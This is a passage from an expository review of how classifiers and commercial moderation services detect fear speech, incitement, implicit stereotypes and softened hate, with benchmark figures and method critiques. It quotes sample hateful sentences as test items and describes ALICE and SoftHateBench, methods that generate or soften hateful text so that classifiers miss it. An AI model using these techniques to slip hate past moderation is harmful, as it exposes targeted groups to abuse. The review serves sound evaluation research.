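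In *On the rise of fear speech in online social media* (2023), Saha, Garimella and colleagues repeated the exercise on Gab, a loosely moderated social network. They labelled about 10,000 posts, of which about 4,000 contained hate speech and 1,800 contained fear speech, with some overlap. Perspective's average toxicity score was 0.69 for hate speech, 0.51 for fear speech and 0.47 for ordinary posts. The researchers concluded that it would be very hard to find fear speech with such a tool. The gap of 0.04 between fear speech and ordinary posts makes that plausible, but averages can't confirm it because they don't show how much the scores overlap. Perspective was designed to detect toxic language, so it could correctly give a polite but frightening post a low score.

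One of the Gab posts describes South Americans marching through Mexico towards the US border as an invading force and a threat to national security. It calls for the government to use force against them if necessary, but contains no slurs or swear words.

The team's own classifier, based on BERT, scored 0.63 in macro-F1 on Gab. Low agreement on the labels limits what such scores can mean. Fleiss' kappa was only 0.36 for the WhatsApp messages and 0.34 for the Gab posts, so a classifier may disagree with the majority label on a message about which people also disagree. Good labels are still scarce. *From Emotion to Expression* (2026), a review of the field, describes the core fear-speech datasets as small and looks for reusable labels in work on propaganda and immigration.

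Newer models can detect attempts to frighten people, a task from a neighbouring field, but they may flag too much. *Fear Doesn't Go Viral, It Lingers* (2026) used Gemini 3 Flash to find TikTok videos that try to make people afraid of certain foods. On 734 videos where two annotators agreed, the model found 99% of the fear videos, but 28% of the videos it flagged were false alarms. That share rose to 36% when the disputed videos were included.

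The researchers tested whether including the search keyword in the prompt had caused this. When they removed it and ran 770 videos again, 98.4% of the labels stayed the same, so the keyword made little difference. The model could still have reacted to alarming words in the videos. Pairing a warning about contaminated lettuce with a scare story about lettuce would be a useful way to test that.

### What collections of violent posts can test

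Whether a news report of violence counts as violent depends on the dataset. Chen, Beland and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Platform Violence Detection on Social Media*, labelled 30,000 posts from Reddit, Parler and an incel forum. Their definition required a threat or use of physical force that was likely to cause harm. A post reporting a shooting at a mosque didn't count because it didn't support the attack. They say that an older collection of YouTube comments treats such reports differently. A classifier trained on the YouTube labels could therefore recognise a news report and still flag it, because it learned the labelling rule correctly.

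Chen and colleagues also excluded calls for a country to use force when the writer was an ordinary user with no control over an army. That rule would probably exclude the Gab post about the border, although the post is a clear case of fear speech. A death threat to someone on the other side of the world would still count, even if the writer could never carry it out, because the threat itself could cause psychological harm.

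Only 243 of the 30,000 posts received a violent label. The three annotators disagreed about 676 posts, which is 2.3% of the total but roughly three-quarters of the posts that at least one of them considered violent. Common difficulties included conditional statements ("If X happens, then people should Y"), jokes, and metaphors such as "destroying" an opponent in a debate. Pairs built around these forms would test the distinction between a call to act and talk about it more directly than plain death threats do, but builders would have to discard many pairs because annotators could not agree on a label.

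Chen and colleagues also trained a lexical baseline on equal numbers of violent and non-violent posts. Guessing would have been right half the time.

| Training data | Test data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| New collection | New collection | 73.6% |
| YouTube | YouTube | 82.2% |
| New collection | YouTube | 72.3% |
| YouTube | New collection | 68.0% |

They take the last two rows as evidence that violent language is similar across platforms. That is plausible, since the baseline can only have learned vocabulary. But they chose the non-violent posts at random, and under 1% of the collection was violent, so most of the non-violent posts were probably about unrelated topics. A classifier can separate "Hang the traitors" from a remark about tax policy without understanding incitement. On matched pairs of calls and reports, the same baseline might do little better than guessing. Even on the easier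 test with randomly chosen posts, it missed threats that used euphemisms or historical references, such as mentions of guillotines.

A 2023 competition on Bengali text stayed closer to the topic of violence. *BanglaNLP at BLP-2023 Task 1* (2023) describes the data as YouTube comments on nine violent incidents, divided into direct violence, passive violence and non-violence. Of the 2,700 training comments, 389 were direct violence and 922 were passive. But the passive class includes both insults and justifications of violence, so a classifier can do well on it by recognising abuse. HateCheck also includes threats, but it quotes hate speech only in posts that criticise it, so it can't test neutral reporting either.

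Mahajan and Rangaswamy (2025), in *Extreme Speech Classification in the Era of LLMs*, tested a related distinction on 4,933 Indian posts. All the posts were extreme speech, and the models had to sort them into derogatory speech, exclusionary speech and dangerous speech (speech that could lead to physical harm). The table shows F1 for dangerous speech on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model | Without extra training | After training on the dataset |
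|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.2 | 81.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47.3 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o | 48.6 | not tested |

These 2024 models did badly without extra training. Labelling every test post dangerous would have given an F1 score of about 46, nearly as high as GPT-4o's. Training on about 3,200 labelled examples made Llama, a small model, a much better classifier. It may have learned Indian political references that signal a threat, or which words the annotators tended to mark as dangerous. The F1 scores don't show which. Since none of the posts were benign, the test doesn't measure whether the models would flag a journalist who quoted a dangerous one.

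### Incitement and severity in Persian posts

*From Triage to Impact* (Kalhor, Kamandloo and colleagues, October 2026) presented a benchmark of 1,200 Persian posts from X and Instagram, with 300 each of offensive language, hate speech, dangerous speech and harmless text. For each harmful post, Gemini 3.5 Flash recorded details including the target, the severity (low, medium, high or severe) and the tactics used, of which there could be several.

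Incitement had by far the strongest link with severity. Gemini rated 70% of the posts that contained incitement as severe. To compare tactics, Kalhor and colleagues used Cramér's V, a measure that is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they are perfectly associated. Here, one variable is whether a tactic is present and the other is the severity level, so the formula is:

V = √(χ² ÷ n)

The χ² (chi-squared) statistic measures how far the observed counts are from those expected if tactic and severity were unrelated. The number of harmful posts is n. For incitement, V is √(645.77 ÷ 900), or 0.847.

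| Tactic | Cramér's V |
|---|---|
| Incitement to violence or harm | 0.847 |
| Slurs or derogatory language | 0.363 |
| Calls for discrimination or exclusion | 0.325 |
| Harmful stereotyping | 0.282 |
| Dehumanisation | 0.266 |
| Conspiracy theories | 0.088 |

Cramér's V measures the strength of a link but not its direction. Posts with stereotypes mostly received lower severity ratings, so the figure of 0.282 doesn't mean that stereotyping made a post moderately severe.

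The 0.847 figure for incitement needs caution because the method partly built in the link between incitement and severity. Gemini identified the tactics in a post and used them to rate its severity in the same answer. Its instructions defined dangerous speech as hate speech that incites people to violence or serious harm, and gave a high risk of inciting violence as an example of a possible impact. A third of the harmful posts were in the benchmark because they fitted that definition. The figure is good evidence that Gemini consistently rates incitement as severe, but weaker evidence that incitement leads to worse consequences. It also doesn't measure how accurately Gemini recognises incitement.

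Human checks partly support the labels. Two native speakers independently labelled 100 of the posts, and the first author settled their disagreements. Gemini's tactic labels matched the final ones well, with an F1 of 90.1 out of 100 across all tactics. The two speakers chose the same severity level only 62% of the time, although they were seldom far apart. Severity ratings from people who hadn't seen the tactic labels would give a fairer estimate of the link between tactics and severity.

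Kalhor and colleagues also asked eight other models to put each post in one of the four categories. The best, Grok 4.6, had a macro-F1 of 82.8, and the worst, a small version of Qwen3, had 48.0. These figures average over all four categories, so they don't show how often a model confused a call to violence with an insult. The benchmark doesn't pair calls to violence with reports of them, so even a perfect score wouldn't show whether a model can tell a call from news coverage of it.

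### Can a text reveal intent?

Some researchers doubt that any classifier can enforce platforms' abuse policies from text alone. In *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content on social media* (2025), Wang, Koneru and colleagues point out that the policies of X, Instagram and TikTok define some abuse by what the user intends. Short texts are rarely enough to establish intent. They conclude that classifiers need more information, such as the rest of the conversation or the user's history.

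Researchers seldom provide the context needed to judge intent. Of the 42 datasets of online abuse reviewed, 20 mentioned intent in the instructions to annotators and 15 gave annotators any context. Only three did both and also asked annotators to identify the target. Of the 168 papers reviewed on detection methods, 16 used information about the user.

Their examples of classifier failures are less persuasive. ToxicBERT, an older classifier, flagged "I'm going to kill you if you leave the dishes for me again" as a threat. Most readers can tell from the mention of dishes that the writer is exaggerating, so the text contained the necessary cue and the model missed it. The other models they tried were GPT-3.5 and four classifiers that they say relied heavily on individual words. Better models could fix many of these mistakes, but not the deeper problem that two people can write the same sentence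 with different intentions.

One reply is that nobody else has direct access to intent either. Courts infer it from what people say and do, and Wang and colleagues themselves give the example of a signature, which the law treats as evidence that someone meant to agree to a contract. Platforms can also write rules that rely on outward evidence of intent. Instagram's policy allowed users to share hate speech in order to challenge it, but asked them to "express your intent clearly". A classifier can check whether a post does that without knowing what its author thinks.

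Observable evidence can also come from outside the text. The Council of Europe's *Toolkit for analysing a case of hate speech* breaks context and influence into clues that an assessor can grade, such as how regularly the public shows support for the targeted group and how much influence the speaker has over the audience. A platform could give a classifier some of this information along with the post.

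The reply works well for the call and the news report at the start of this section, because the words "A leaflet told people" show that the text is reporting a call. It works less well when someone copies the original call without comment. Under the Rabat Plan, merely distributing a message isn't enough for incitement, but a classifier that sees only the text must give the copy and the original the same score. People can also fake the cues, just as they can disguise hate as counter-speech: "I'm just reporting that everyone is meeting at eight, and it would be a shame if you missed it."

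Wang and colleagues suggest that platforms ask users about their purpose when they share certain posts. The answers would give moderators more evidence and might make some users reconsider, although a determined agitator could lie. A builder could test whether a classifier uses such evidence by keeping the text the same and changing only the context. For example, "The hostel must be empty by midnight" would be benign from a fire officer after a gas leak and harmful from the organiser of the crowd at the bridge. A classifier that receives those details should label the two posts differently, which it couldn't do from the words alone.

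## Can classifiers recognise a stereotype stated without offensive words?

"Fruit pickers don't look after their children" attacks a group in everyday words, so a filter that looks for slurs will let it through. *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) describes abuse without offensive words and harmless uses of offensive words as "two sides of the same coin". The tests of reclaimed slurs and quoted hate cover the harmless uses. Tests of implicit hate cover abuse without offensive words, and many of their harmful texts are stereotypes.

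### How a plain sentence carries a stereotype

A stereotype is a generalised belief about a group, and people often express one as a generic statement, such as "Fruit pickers steal". *Linguistic stereotyping in natural language* (Beukeboom, 2025) describes two ways such sentences generalise. They move from individuals to the whole group ("this picker", "these pickers", "fruit pickers"), and from single acts to lasting traits ("took a bicycle", "steals", "is dishonest"). Each step removes detail that a reader could check.

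A generic statement contains no number, so exceptions don't refute it. *Differentiation and Generic Sentences* points out that people may accept "Birds lay eggs" but reject "Birds are female", because laying eggs sets birds apart from mammals and being female doesn't. It also cites a finding that whether people expected a lawyer to be greedy depended more on whether they accepted "Lawyers are greedy" than on how many lawyers they thought were greedy. Rare but serious harms make generics easier to accept, according to experiments in *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences*. A few thefts could therefore make "Fruit pickers steal" sound true.

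Writers can also imply a stereotype without stating it. The question "When will fruit pickers stop stealing?" presupposes that they steal, and anyone who answers "next year" has accepted that they do. Other sentences leave the reader to infer the stereotype. *Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019) gives the example "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women", from which most people infer that women are less qualified.

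Benign twins for a stereotype can keep most of its words:

| What the text does | Text | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Generalises | "Fruit pickers steal from the shops in town." | Harmful |
| Presupposes the generalisation | "When will fruit pickers stop stealing from the shops in town?" | Harmful |
| Reports an event | "Two fruit pickers stole from a shop in town on Friday." | Benign |
| Reports a statistic | "Police charged three of the town's 400 fruit pickers with stealing from shops last year." | Benign |
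| Criticises the stereotype | "It's a lie that fruit pickers steal from the shops in town." | Benign |

*GeniL* (2024), a dataset in nine languages, similarly separates sentences that promote a generalisation from those that only mention one. Of the benign examples in these pairs, the statistic is the easiest to misuse, because someone can add "How many more before we close the hostel?" and turn an accurate figure into an argument against the whole group.

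Changing the group a sentence names is a less reliable way to make a twin. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Eder (2021), in *Implicitly Abusive Language*, note that accusations of crime are abusive whichever group they name, but other stereotypes are tied to particular groups. For example, the remark that women belong in the kitchen makes little sense if "women" is replaced with "Jews".

A single swap can also mislead, as Stepanova, Titov and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Minimal Pair*, found when they measured bias in language models. Llama 3.1 8B considered "are good at math" more likely after "Girls" than after "Boys", by 0.33 on a logarithmic scale. That looks like a bias in favour of girls, but the model also considered "are bad at math" more likely after "Girls", by 0.48. Subtracting one difference from the other shows that it linked being good at maths with boys:

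(−0.33) − (−0.48) = +0.15

Between 17% and 30% of the stereotypes produced such contradictions, depending on the model and language. A moderation test can guard against this with a crossed design that adds "Fruit pickers share" and "Teachers share" to "Fruit pickers steal" and "Teachers steal".

### Three datasets of implied hate

*Understanding Abuse* (2017) distinguished implicit from explicit abuse, but researchers at the time had few suitable examples of implicit abuse. Three later datasets supplied many, each in a different way.

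Sap and colleagues collected 44,671 posts from Reddit, Twitter and hate sites. Three crowd workers per post recorded whether it was offensive and, if so, which group it targeted and a short statement of what it implied about that group, such as "women are less qualified". The workers agreed 76% of the time on whether a post was offensive. Language models of the time, GPT and GPT-2, reached an F1 of about 80 out of 100 at identifying offensive posts but were poor at stating the stereotype. They may have identified many posts as offensive without inferring what the posts implied.

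In *Latent Hatred* (2021), ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues started with 4.7 million tweets from accounts linked to prominent American hate groups. They removed tweets with openly abusive words and had crowd workers label a selection of the rest. The workers judged 4,909 tweets implicitly hateful and 13,291 not hateful. Because both kinds came from the same accounts, a classifier couldn't separate them just by recognising their authors. Research assistants then sorted the hateful tweets into six main categories, including stereotypes, irony and incitement.

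The best classifier, a version of BERT, had an F1 of 70.4. A lexical baseline reached 64.4, so much of the classifiers' performance came from vocabulary, even after the researchers had removed the offensive words. BERT missed 23.3% of the stereotype tweets but only 5.5% of the threatening ones. That comparison is unreliable, because the collection originally had just 57 threatening tweets. To find more, the researchers used an earlier classifier's predictions and took posts from other datasets, and they acknowledge that both sources can make the task easier.

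BERT also tended to classify harmless tweets containing words such as "Jew" and "Black" as stereotypes. Removing slurs from a dataset can therefore lead a classifier to rely on identity words instead.

In *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) tried to prevent this by generating almost equal numbers of toxic and benign statements about each of 13 minority groups. They gave the language model GPT-3 lists of example sentences about a group, and it continued each list with similar sentences. This produced 274,186 statements, of which 98.2% contained no swear words or slurs.

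For about 14,000 statements, the researchers also steered GPT-3 towards texts that would fool a classifier. Their method, ALICE, chose each next word by combining two probabilities:

score = 0.5 × log p(word, according to GPT-3) + 0.5 × log p(wrong label, according to the classifier)

The first term keeps the sentence fluent. When GPT-3 continues a list of toxic examples, the second term favours words that raise the classifier's confidence that the sentence is benign.

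ALICE worked partly by making the sentences less toxic. Hartvigsen and colleagues generated sentences from the same prompts with and without ALICE and asked people to rate them from 1 (clearly benign) to 5 (very offensive). For toxic prompts, ALICE lowered the average rating from 3.75 to 2.97 and the share of sentences judged toxic from 67.7% to 40.3%. A classifier that passed more of the ALICE sentences would often have been right. The ratings also show that some of ToxiGen's training labels are wrong, because the labels come from the prompts and a harmless sentence from a toxic prompt is still labelled toxic.

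HateBERT had an AUC of 0.57, barely better than guessing, on the 792 statements that people had checked. ALICE had produced some of these statements to fool HateBERT.

### Why datasets cover implicit abuse poorly

Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Eder read 500 examples of supposedly implicit abuse from each of five datasets, including one by Sap and colleagues. On average, 12.4% were stereotypes and another 15.0% portrayed a group as criminals or wrongdoers. The researchers couldn't say what made 23.9% abusive, often because the post depended on a missing link or picture. A further 14.5% contained an abusive word that their word list had missed.

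They also found cues that could reveal whether a post was abusive. In the collection by Sap and colleagues, 93.8% of posts that mentioned Jews were abusive, compared with 67.3% of those that mentioned women. Jokes made up about 41% of the implicit examples from that collection. Many were a question followed by a short answer, and more than 80% of posts with that pattern were abusive, so a classifier could learn to flag the pattern itself.

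Wiegand and colleagues blame the choice of benign texts. A dataset that covers every kind of abuse can't easily include suitable benign texts for each, so they recommend smaller datasets for particular kinds of abuse. For stereotypes, the benign texts should mention the same groups and be negative in tone, like "Muslims groan under the recession". Texts that report a stereotype would also make good hard negatives. In a sample of 50 tweets containing the claim "homosexuality is unnatural", 76% reported the claim and opposed it.

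A year later, the same researchers built such a dataset for *Identifying Implicitly Abusive Remarks about Identity Groups using a Linguistically Informed Approach* (Wiegand, Eder and Ruppenhofer, 2022). Every sentence had to name gay people, Jews, Muslims or women, followed by a negative verb, and none contained a word from a large list of abusive terms. Crowd workers judged 56% of the 2,221 English sentences abusive. The sentences they did not judge abusive included "Women dread return of Taliban overseas."

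The table shows how existing classifiers did on these sentences. None had been trained on them. Guessing would give an average of 50% in the last column.

| System | Abusive sentences flagged | Other sentences passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa trained on Dynahate | 98.0% | 19.6% | 58.8% |
| RoBERTa trained on Social Bias Frames | 90.4% | 26.1% | 58.3% |
| Perspective | 65.3% | 59.1% | 62.2% |
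| RoBERTa trained on Latent Hatred | 57.8% | 67.3% | 62.6% |
| Three linguistic rules | 76.0% | 67.8% | 71.9% |
| One person | 85.4% | 77.8% | 81.6% |

The classifier trained on Dynahate caught nearly all the abuse, but it also flagged four-fifths of the other sentences. Over 80% of Dynahate's benign texts about these groups are reports of abuse, negations, or positive or neutral remarks, so the classifier was trained on few plain negative sentences that weren't abusive. It seems to have learned that a group's name combined with a negative verb means abuse.

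The linguistic rules first clear any sentence about a single event. They flag the rest if the sentence presents the group as a wrongdoer, or as having the opposite attitude to the one most people would expect, such as disliking peace. Separating single events from habits scored 67.7 out of 100 in macro-F1 on its own, compared with 62.2 for Perspective. This suggests that a generalising form is itself a useful cue. The rules still rely partly on vocabulary, because they identify wrongdoers using a list of 491 verbs.

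People found some of the sentences ambiguous. For example, "Women overuse makeup" could be a claim of fact or a prejudice. The "one person" in the table was one of the five crowd workers whose majority vote set the label, so the figure probably overstates how well a new reader would do.

### How SoftHateBench softens hate

In *SoftHateBench*, Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026) aimed to keep a hostile view constant while changing how openly a text expressed it. They call the resulting texts "soft hate", meaning apparently reasonable arguments that lead the reader towards excluding a group. They began with about 266,000 posts from six public datasets, filtered them to 16,426 hateful ones, and used DeepSeek-V3.1 to extract each post's target and hostile conclusion.

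The model then worked backwards from the conclusion to an argument for it. The method comes from a theory of argument called the Argumentum Model of Topics. Applied to the fruit pickers, it would give these parts:

| Part | Example | Does it appear in the text? |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | "Fruit pickers should leave town." | No |
| General rule | "If a group harms a town, it should leave." | No |
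| Premise | "Fruit pickers harm this town." | No |
| Shared belief | "Rising crime harms a town." | Yes |
| Claim about the group | "Fruit pickers have brought crime to this town." | Yes |

To choose between possible arguments, the researchers scored how strongly each step supported the next and how much effort it would take to follow:

relevance = log((effect + ε) ÷ (cost + ε))

The effect is the probability, according to a separate model, that one statement follows from another, multiplied by the probability that the two don't contradict each other. The cost rises when the support is weak, the wording is unexpected or the next statement adds little. ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The search kept the three best candidates at each step and rejected texts that a filter of two hate classifiers classified as unsafe.

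Human annotators helped select 4,745 of the arguments. DeepSeek then wrote two vaguer versions of each, both without the group's name. The first used an indirect reference instead, and the second turned the argument into a social media post with disclaimers and hints. In a published example, the original post mentions setting fire to a woman's headscarf. The first version mentions that schools and governments have banned headscarves, and the second, vaguer one begins "I'm not against anyone's personal beliefs".

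Su and colleagues tested 12 systems on the originals and all three soft versions. The table shows the percentage of texts each system flagged.

| System | Original | Soft, group named | Soft, group disguised | Soft, group and hostility disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateBERT (IMSyPP version) | 77.9 | 38.0 | 30.4 | 17.0 |
| HateBERT (GroNLP version) | 25.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| HateRoBERTa | 68.9 | 12.3 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
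| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 83.0 | 35.7 | 18.4 | 24.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 91.6 | 70.4 | 49.4 | 49.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 78.7 | 48.9 | 28.6 | 10.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.4 | 73.5 | 56.8 | 42.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 94.8 | 64.6 | 40.8 | 30.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 93.5 | 72.8 | 53.9 | 23.0 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 82.2 | 61.1 | 37.0 | 10.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 71.2 | 16.5 | 5.2 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 57.9 | 27.7 | 70.8 | 42.1 |
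| Average | 76.8 | 43.5 | 32.9 | 21.2 |

The older classifiers did worst. Language models did better but still missed at least half of the vaguest texts. Qwen3Guard was an exception and flagged far more texts when the group's name was disguised. Su and colleagues suggest that it is sensitive to coded references. All 12 systems date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may do better.

### Does the fall show a keyword shortcut?

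Reliance on keywords would produce this fall in detection, but the absence of slurs can't fully explain it. HateRoBERTa, which was trained on Dynahate, flagged only 12.3% of the soft texts that named the group. A RoBERTa model trained on the same dataset had flagged 98% of the abusive sentences in the 2022 test by Wiegand and colleagues, and those sentences also contained no abusive words. They were blunt, with a negative verb straight after the group's name. The soft texts may lack that cue or be less clearly hateful.

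The choice of texts also exaggerates the fall. Su and colleagues kept an original post only if more than seven of 11 detectors flagged it, and at least five of those detectors were also among the 12 systems tested. This rule favoured originals that were easy to detect, while the soft texts had passed a filter meant to remove openly hateful ones.

Three trained annotators judged all three soft versions of each of 500 arguments. A text counted as valid soft hate if a majority of them could infer a hostile view from it without relying on slurs or threats.

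| Soft version | Hostile view clear to annotators | Group clear to annotators | Flagged by the 12 systems, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group named | 85.0% | 99.8% | 43.5% |
| Group disguised | 76.0% | 75.6% | 32.9% |
| Group and hostility disguised | 64.0% | 68.0% | 21.2% |

Between the first soft version and the last, the share of texts that annotators found hostile fell by 21 percentage points, and the average detection rate fell by 22. The added vagueness seems to have hidden the hostility from people about as much as from the systems. In 32% of the vaguest texts, most annotators couldn't identify the target. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel* (2026), which proposes a method for detecting implicit hate, treats hidden targets and missing context as separate problems because they require different information.

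For both versions, the share of texts the systems flagged was still about 42 percentage points below the share the annotators found hostile. A difference in rules might explain this gap, which is hard to attribute to ambiguity. The annotators looked for a hostile view, whereas a moderation classifier is meant to detect rule violations. The benchmark's subtitle describes this hostility as "policy-compliant". A platform that bans only slurs, threats and open calls for exclusion could reasonably allow a post about headscarf bans, especially with the threat to burn one removed.

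Results for different targets support this explanation. GPT-5 mini flagged 85% of the first soft texts about gay and lesbian people but only 20% of those about elites, a group that many hate-speech rules don't protect. However, the figure for elites comes from only about 30 texts.

Su and colleagues argue that the systems recognise hostility but fail to infer the missing steps. When the researchers added the hidden premise to the vaguest texts, Qwen3 4B's detection rate rose from 23.0% to 92.4%, and adding the general rule as well raised it to 94.2%. But a premise like "Fruit pickers harm this town" is openly hostile to a named group, so a classifier that reacted to the words "fruit pickers" and "harm" would also improve. Adding the same premise to a text that goes on to reject it would help to separate the two explanations.

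The main test also contained no benign texts, so a system that flagged everything would have scored 100%. In a smaller experiment, the researchers used the same method to write arguments for welcoming or protecting the groups. Annotators' majority labels matched the intended ones for 85.7% of a balanced sample of 500 hostile and benign texts. On a mixed set, GPT-5 mini was right 72.6% of the time, DeepSeek-V3.1 62.3% and GPT-OSS-20B 55.1%. All three scored between 92.8% and 95.1% on HateCheck.

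These benign texts are not very hard negatives, because a system could recognise many of them by their friendly tone. The models' low scores are therefore good evidence of a weakness, a lenient rule or both. Comparing the scores within each pair would help to tell which, as it would with a badly chosen threshold.

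## How often do commercial moderation services over-flag and under-flag?

Many websites use another company's moderation classifier instead of building their own, so a weakness in one service can affect many sites. One such service, Perspective, handled 500 million requests a day at its peak (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026, *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*).

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, audited five of these services between March and August 2024: Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's Moderation API and Perspective. They sent more than five million queries, using texts from four datasets. ToxiGen and Social Bias Frames contain a lot of implicit hate, while the abuse in Civil Comments and HateXplain is mostly explicit.

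The services divide harm into different categories, so for each collection the researchers picked the categories closest to its labels and used the highest score among them. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of benign texts flagged, then the percentage of harmful texts missed.

| Service | ToxiGen | Social Bias Frames | HateXplain | Civil Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.2 / 51.9 | 12.9 / 25.1 | 44.2 / 20.0 | 7.5 / 8.1 |
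| Google | 39.1 / 35.5 | 50.3 / 22.4 | 76.8 / 4.0 | 58.4 / 1.8 |
| Microsoft | 16.4 / 63.9 | 32.0 / 42.0 | 61.2 / 10.3 | 20.4 / 28.1 |
| OpenAI | 5.6 / unclear | 9.0 / 53.4 | 41.1 / 8.9 | 17.1 / 25.6 |
| Perspective | 1.2 / 75.4 | 21.8 / 55.0 | 42.3 / 20.6 | 3.3 / 20.9 |

OpenAI's miss rate on ToxiGen is unclear because the published figures conflict. The paper reports 33.2%, but half of the texts were harmful, and with that split the reported accuracy of 70.3% implies a miss rate of about 54%.

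The researchers ran this test twice, in spring and summer, and got consistent results, so a temporary fault is unlikely to explain the errors. The texts were, if anything, easier to classify than those moderation services normally see, because the researchers kept only the ToxiGen and Civil Comments texts on which every annotator agreed.

### Thresholds and trigger words

Perspective missed three-quarters of the hateful statements in ToxiGen, but its AUC there was 0.83, so it usually gave a hateful statement a higher score than a benign one. It ranked fourth of the five services on ToxiGen by accuracy and second by AUC. It flagged only 1.2% of benign statements, so a lower threshold would have caught more hate with a modest rise in false positives.

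That lower threshold would have flagged even more benign posts in HateXplain, where Perspective already flagged 42.3% of them. Comparing the two datasets approximates the crossed design, because ToxiGen has almost no slurs or swear words and HateXplain has many. The figures show the share of texts Perspective flagged.

| | Harmful | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | 79.4% | 42.3% |
| ToxiGen | 24.6% | 1.2% |

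On average, Perspective flagged 61% of the HateXplain texts and 13% of the ToxiGen texts, a difference of 48 points. Its flag rates for harmful and benign texts differed by 30 points, so the dataset a text came from affected Perspective's decision more than whether the text was harmful. The other four services also flagged more of both the harmful and the benign texts in HateXplain than in ToxiGen.

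A keyword shortcut would produce this pattern, but the comparison can't prove that a shortcut caused it. A language model wrote the ToxiGen statements, while people wrote the HateXplain posts. The two collections also define harm differently, and the researchers may have used different score categories for each. A crossed design would keep these factors constant.

Choosing a new threshold would have done little to reduce Google's errors, because its AUC on HateXplain was 0.52, barely better than guessing. On ToxiGen, its false-positive rate was as high as 99% for statements about Jews and disabled people. Of 400 statements about Jews, half of them benign, it flagged 385.

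Google's service may have treated the names of these groups as signs of hate. Another possible explanation is that its 16 categories include topics, such as "Religion & belief", "Health" and "Politics", as well as kinds of abuse. If these topics counted towards the highest score, the service would have "flagged" a harmless remark about Jews for being about religion, and one about disabled people for being about health. Hartmann and colleagues say that the high rate persisted when they tried other configurations, which counts against this explanation unless those configurations also included topics. They suggest that Google may have chosen to be cautious because it assumed people would check the flags.

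Customers get little help in choosing a threshold. Perspective came with guidance, but OpenAI said only that developers should choose carefully. Google told customers, "You should not depend on the scores for reliability or accuracy."

### Swapping one identity word

Error rates show where a service fails. To find out whether identity words cause the failures, the researchers changed those words and left the rest of each sentence alone. They drew up 34 pairs of terms, each matching a word for a marginalised group with one for a dominant group, such as "Muslim" with "Christian" or "gay" with "straight". The counterfactual token score is the difference between the two results:

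counterfactual token score = score with the dominant group's word − score with the marginalised group's word

For example, "Being Christian is fun" scored 0.36 on average across the five services, and "Being Muslim is fun" scored 0.42. The counterfactual token score is 0.36 − 0.42 = −0.06. A negative score means the marginalised group's word raised the harm score.

This experiment gives the audit's best evidence about causes, because nothing else in the sentence changed. Whether the effect matters depends on the threshold, and at 0.5 both of these sentences would pass. The word "gay" had a much larger average effect, −0.24. If a sentence containing "straight" scored 0.30, an effect of that size would raise the score of the version with "gay" to 0.54, and the service would flag it.

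Most of the sentences came from templates written by Dixon and colleagues, such as "Being gay is great" and "destroy all women". The 25,738 pairs consist of 1,514 sentences, averaging five words each, repeated with 17 different identity terms, so the test was narrower than the number of pairs suggests. More than half the pairs concern LGBTQ people, and none concern disabled people.

Another 9,190 pairs came from real HateXplain posts. About 85% of these posts were hateful, and the share reached 97% for posts about Muslims, leaving roughly 120 benign pairs for that group. Some swaps also produced nonsense, as when a post complaining that the Muslim world was ripping off Christians became one about the Christian world ripping off Christians.

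LGBTQ terms raised the score in every service and in both sets of sentences. Amazon's service had the largest gaps overall, for words about Muslims and Jews, but those gaps disappeared in hateful sentences. A sentence that already scores close to 1 can't go much higher. OpenAI's service had the smallest gaps. For most groups the average effect was small, so the results for "gay" are stronger evidence of a keyword shortcut than the results for identity words in general.

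Words for Asian and Latino people often lowered the score. "Being Asian is fun" scored 0.21, against 0.33 for "Being White is fun", which gives a counterfactual token score of +0.12. Hartmann and colleagues take this as a sign that the services' training data contained too little hate against these groups, which would also explain why the services often missed such hate. But "White" may have raised the second sentence's score, perhaps because racist posts often praise being white. Scoring a sentence with a word unrelated to race, such as "Being tall is fun", would help distinguish these two effects.

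Google's service flagged large numbers of benign texts about religious minorities, yet swapping "Muslim" for "Christian" made little difference to its scores. This puzzled the researchers, who suggest that other words in the texts caused the flags. A religion category could also explain the result, because the score would be high with either word.

### Finding the words that moved a score

Swapping works only for words chosen in advance. To search more widely, the researchers used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each word in a text contributed to its score. SHAP hides different combinations of words and records how the score changes. Take an invented text with just two words, "gay pride":

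| Words the service can see | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 |
| "gay" | 0.5 |
| "pride" | 0.1 |
| Both | 0.3 |

Adding "gay" raises the score by 0.4 when "pride" is hidden and by 0.2 when it is visible, so its contribution is the average, 0.3. Adding "pride" doesn't change the score when "gay" is hidden and lowers it by 0.2 when "gay" is visible, so its contribution is −0.1. The two contributions add up to 0.2, the difference between the score of the full text and the score with both words hidden.

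A 20-word text has more than a million such combinations, so the software tries only some of them. The researchers also limited this part of the audit to the services' mistakes on ToxiGen and HateXplain, but it still took over a million queries, including two weeks of continuous requests to Perspective and Microsoft.

Identity words were prominent in the false alarms. On ToxiGen, the five words that raised OpenAI's scores the most were "gay", "kill", "Chinese", "Muslim" and "Christians". Of the 50 words that raised Google's scores the most, 26 were identity words. In hateful texts that the services missed, words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" lowered the score.

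Word attributions can show that a score depended on "gay" in a particular text, but they are weaker evidence that a service relies too heavily on the word, because the researchers analysed only mistakes. If a service flags a benign text, something in it must have raised the score, and nearly every ToxiGen statement concerns a minority group. Running the same analysis on correctly labelled texts would show whether "gay" raised their scores just as much. If it did, the mistakes would depend on what else the text contained.

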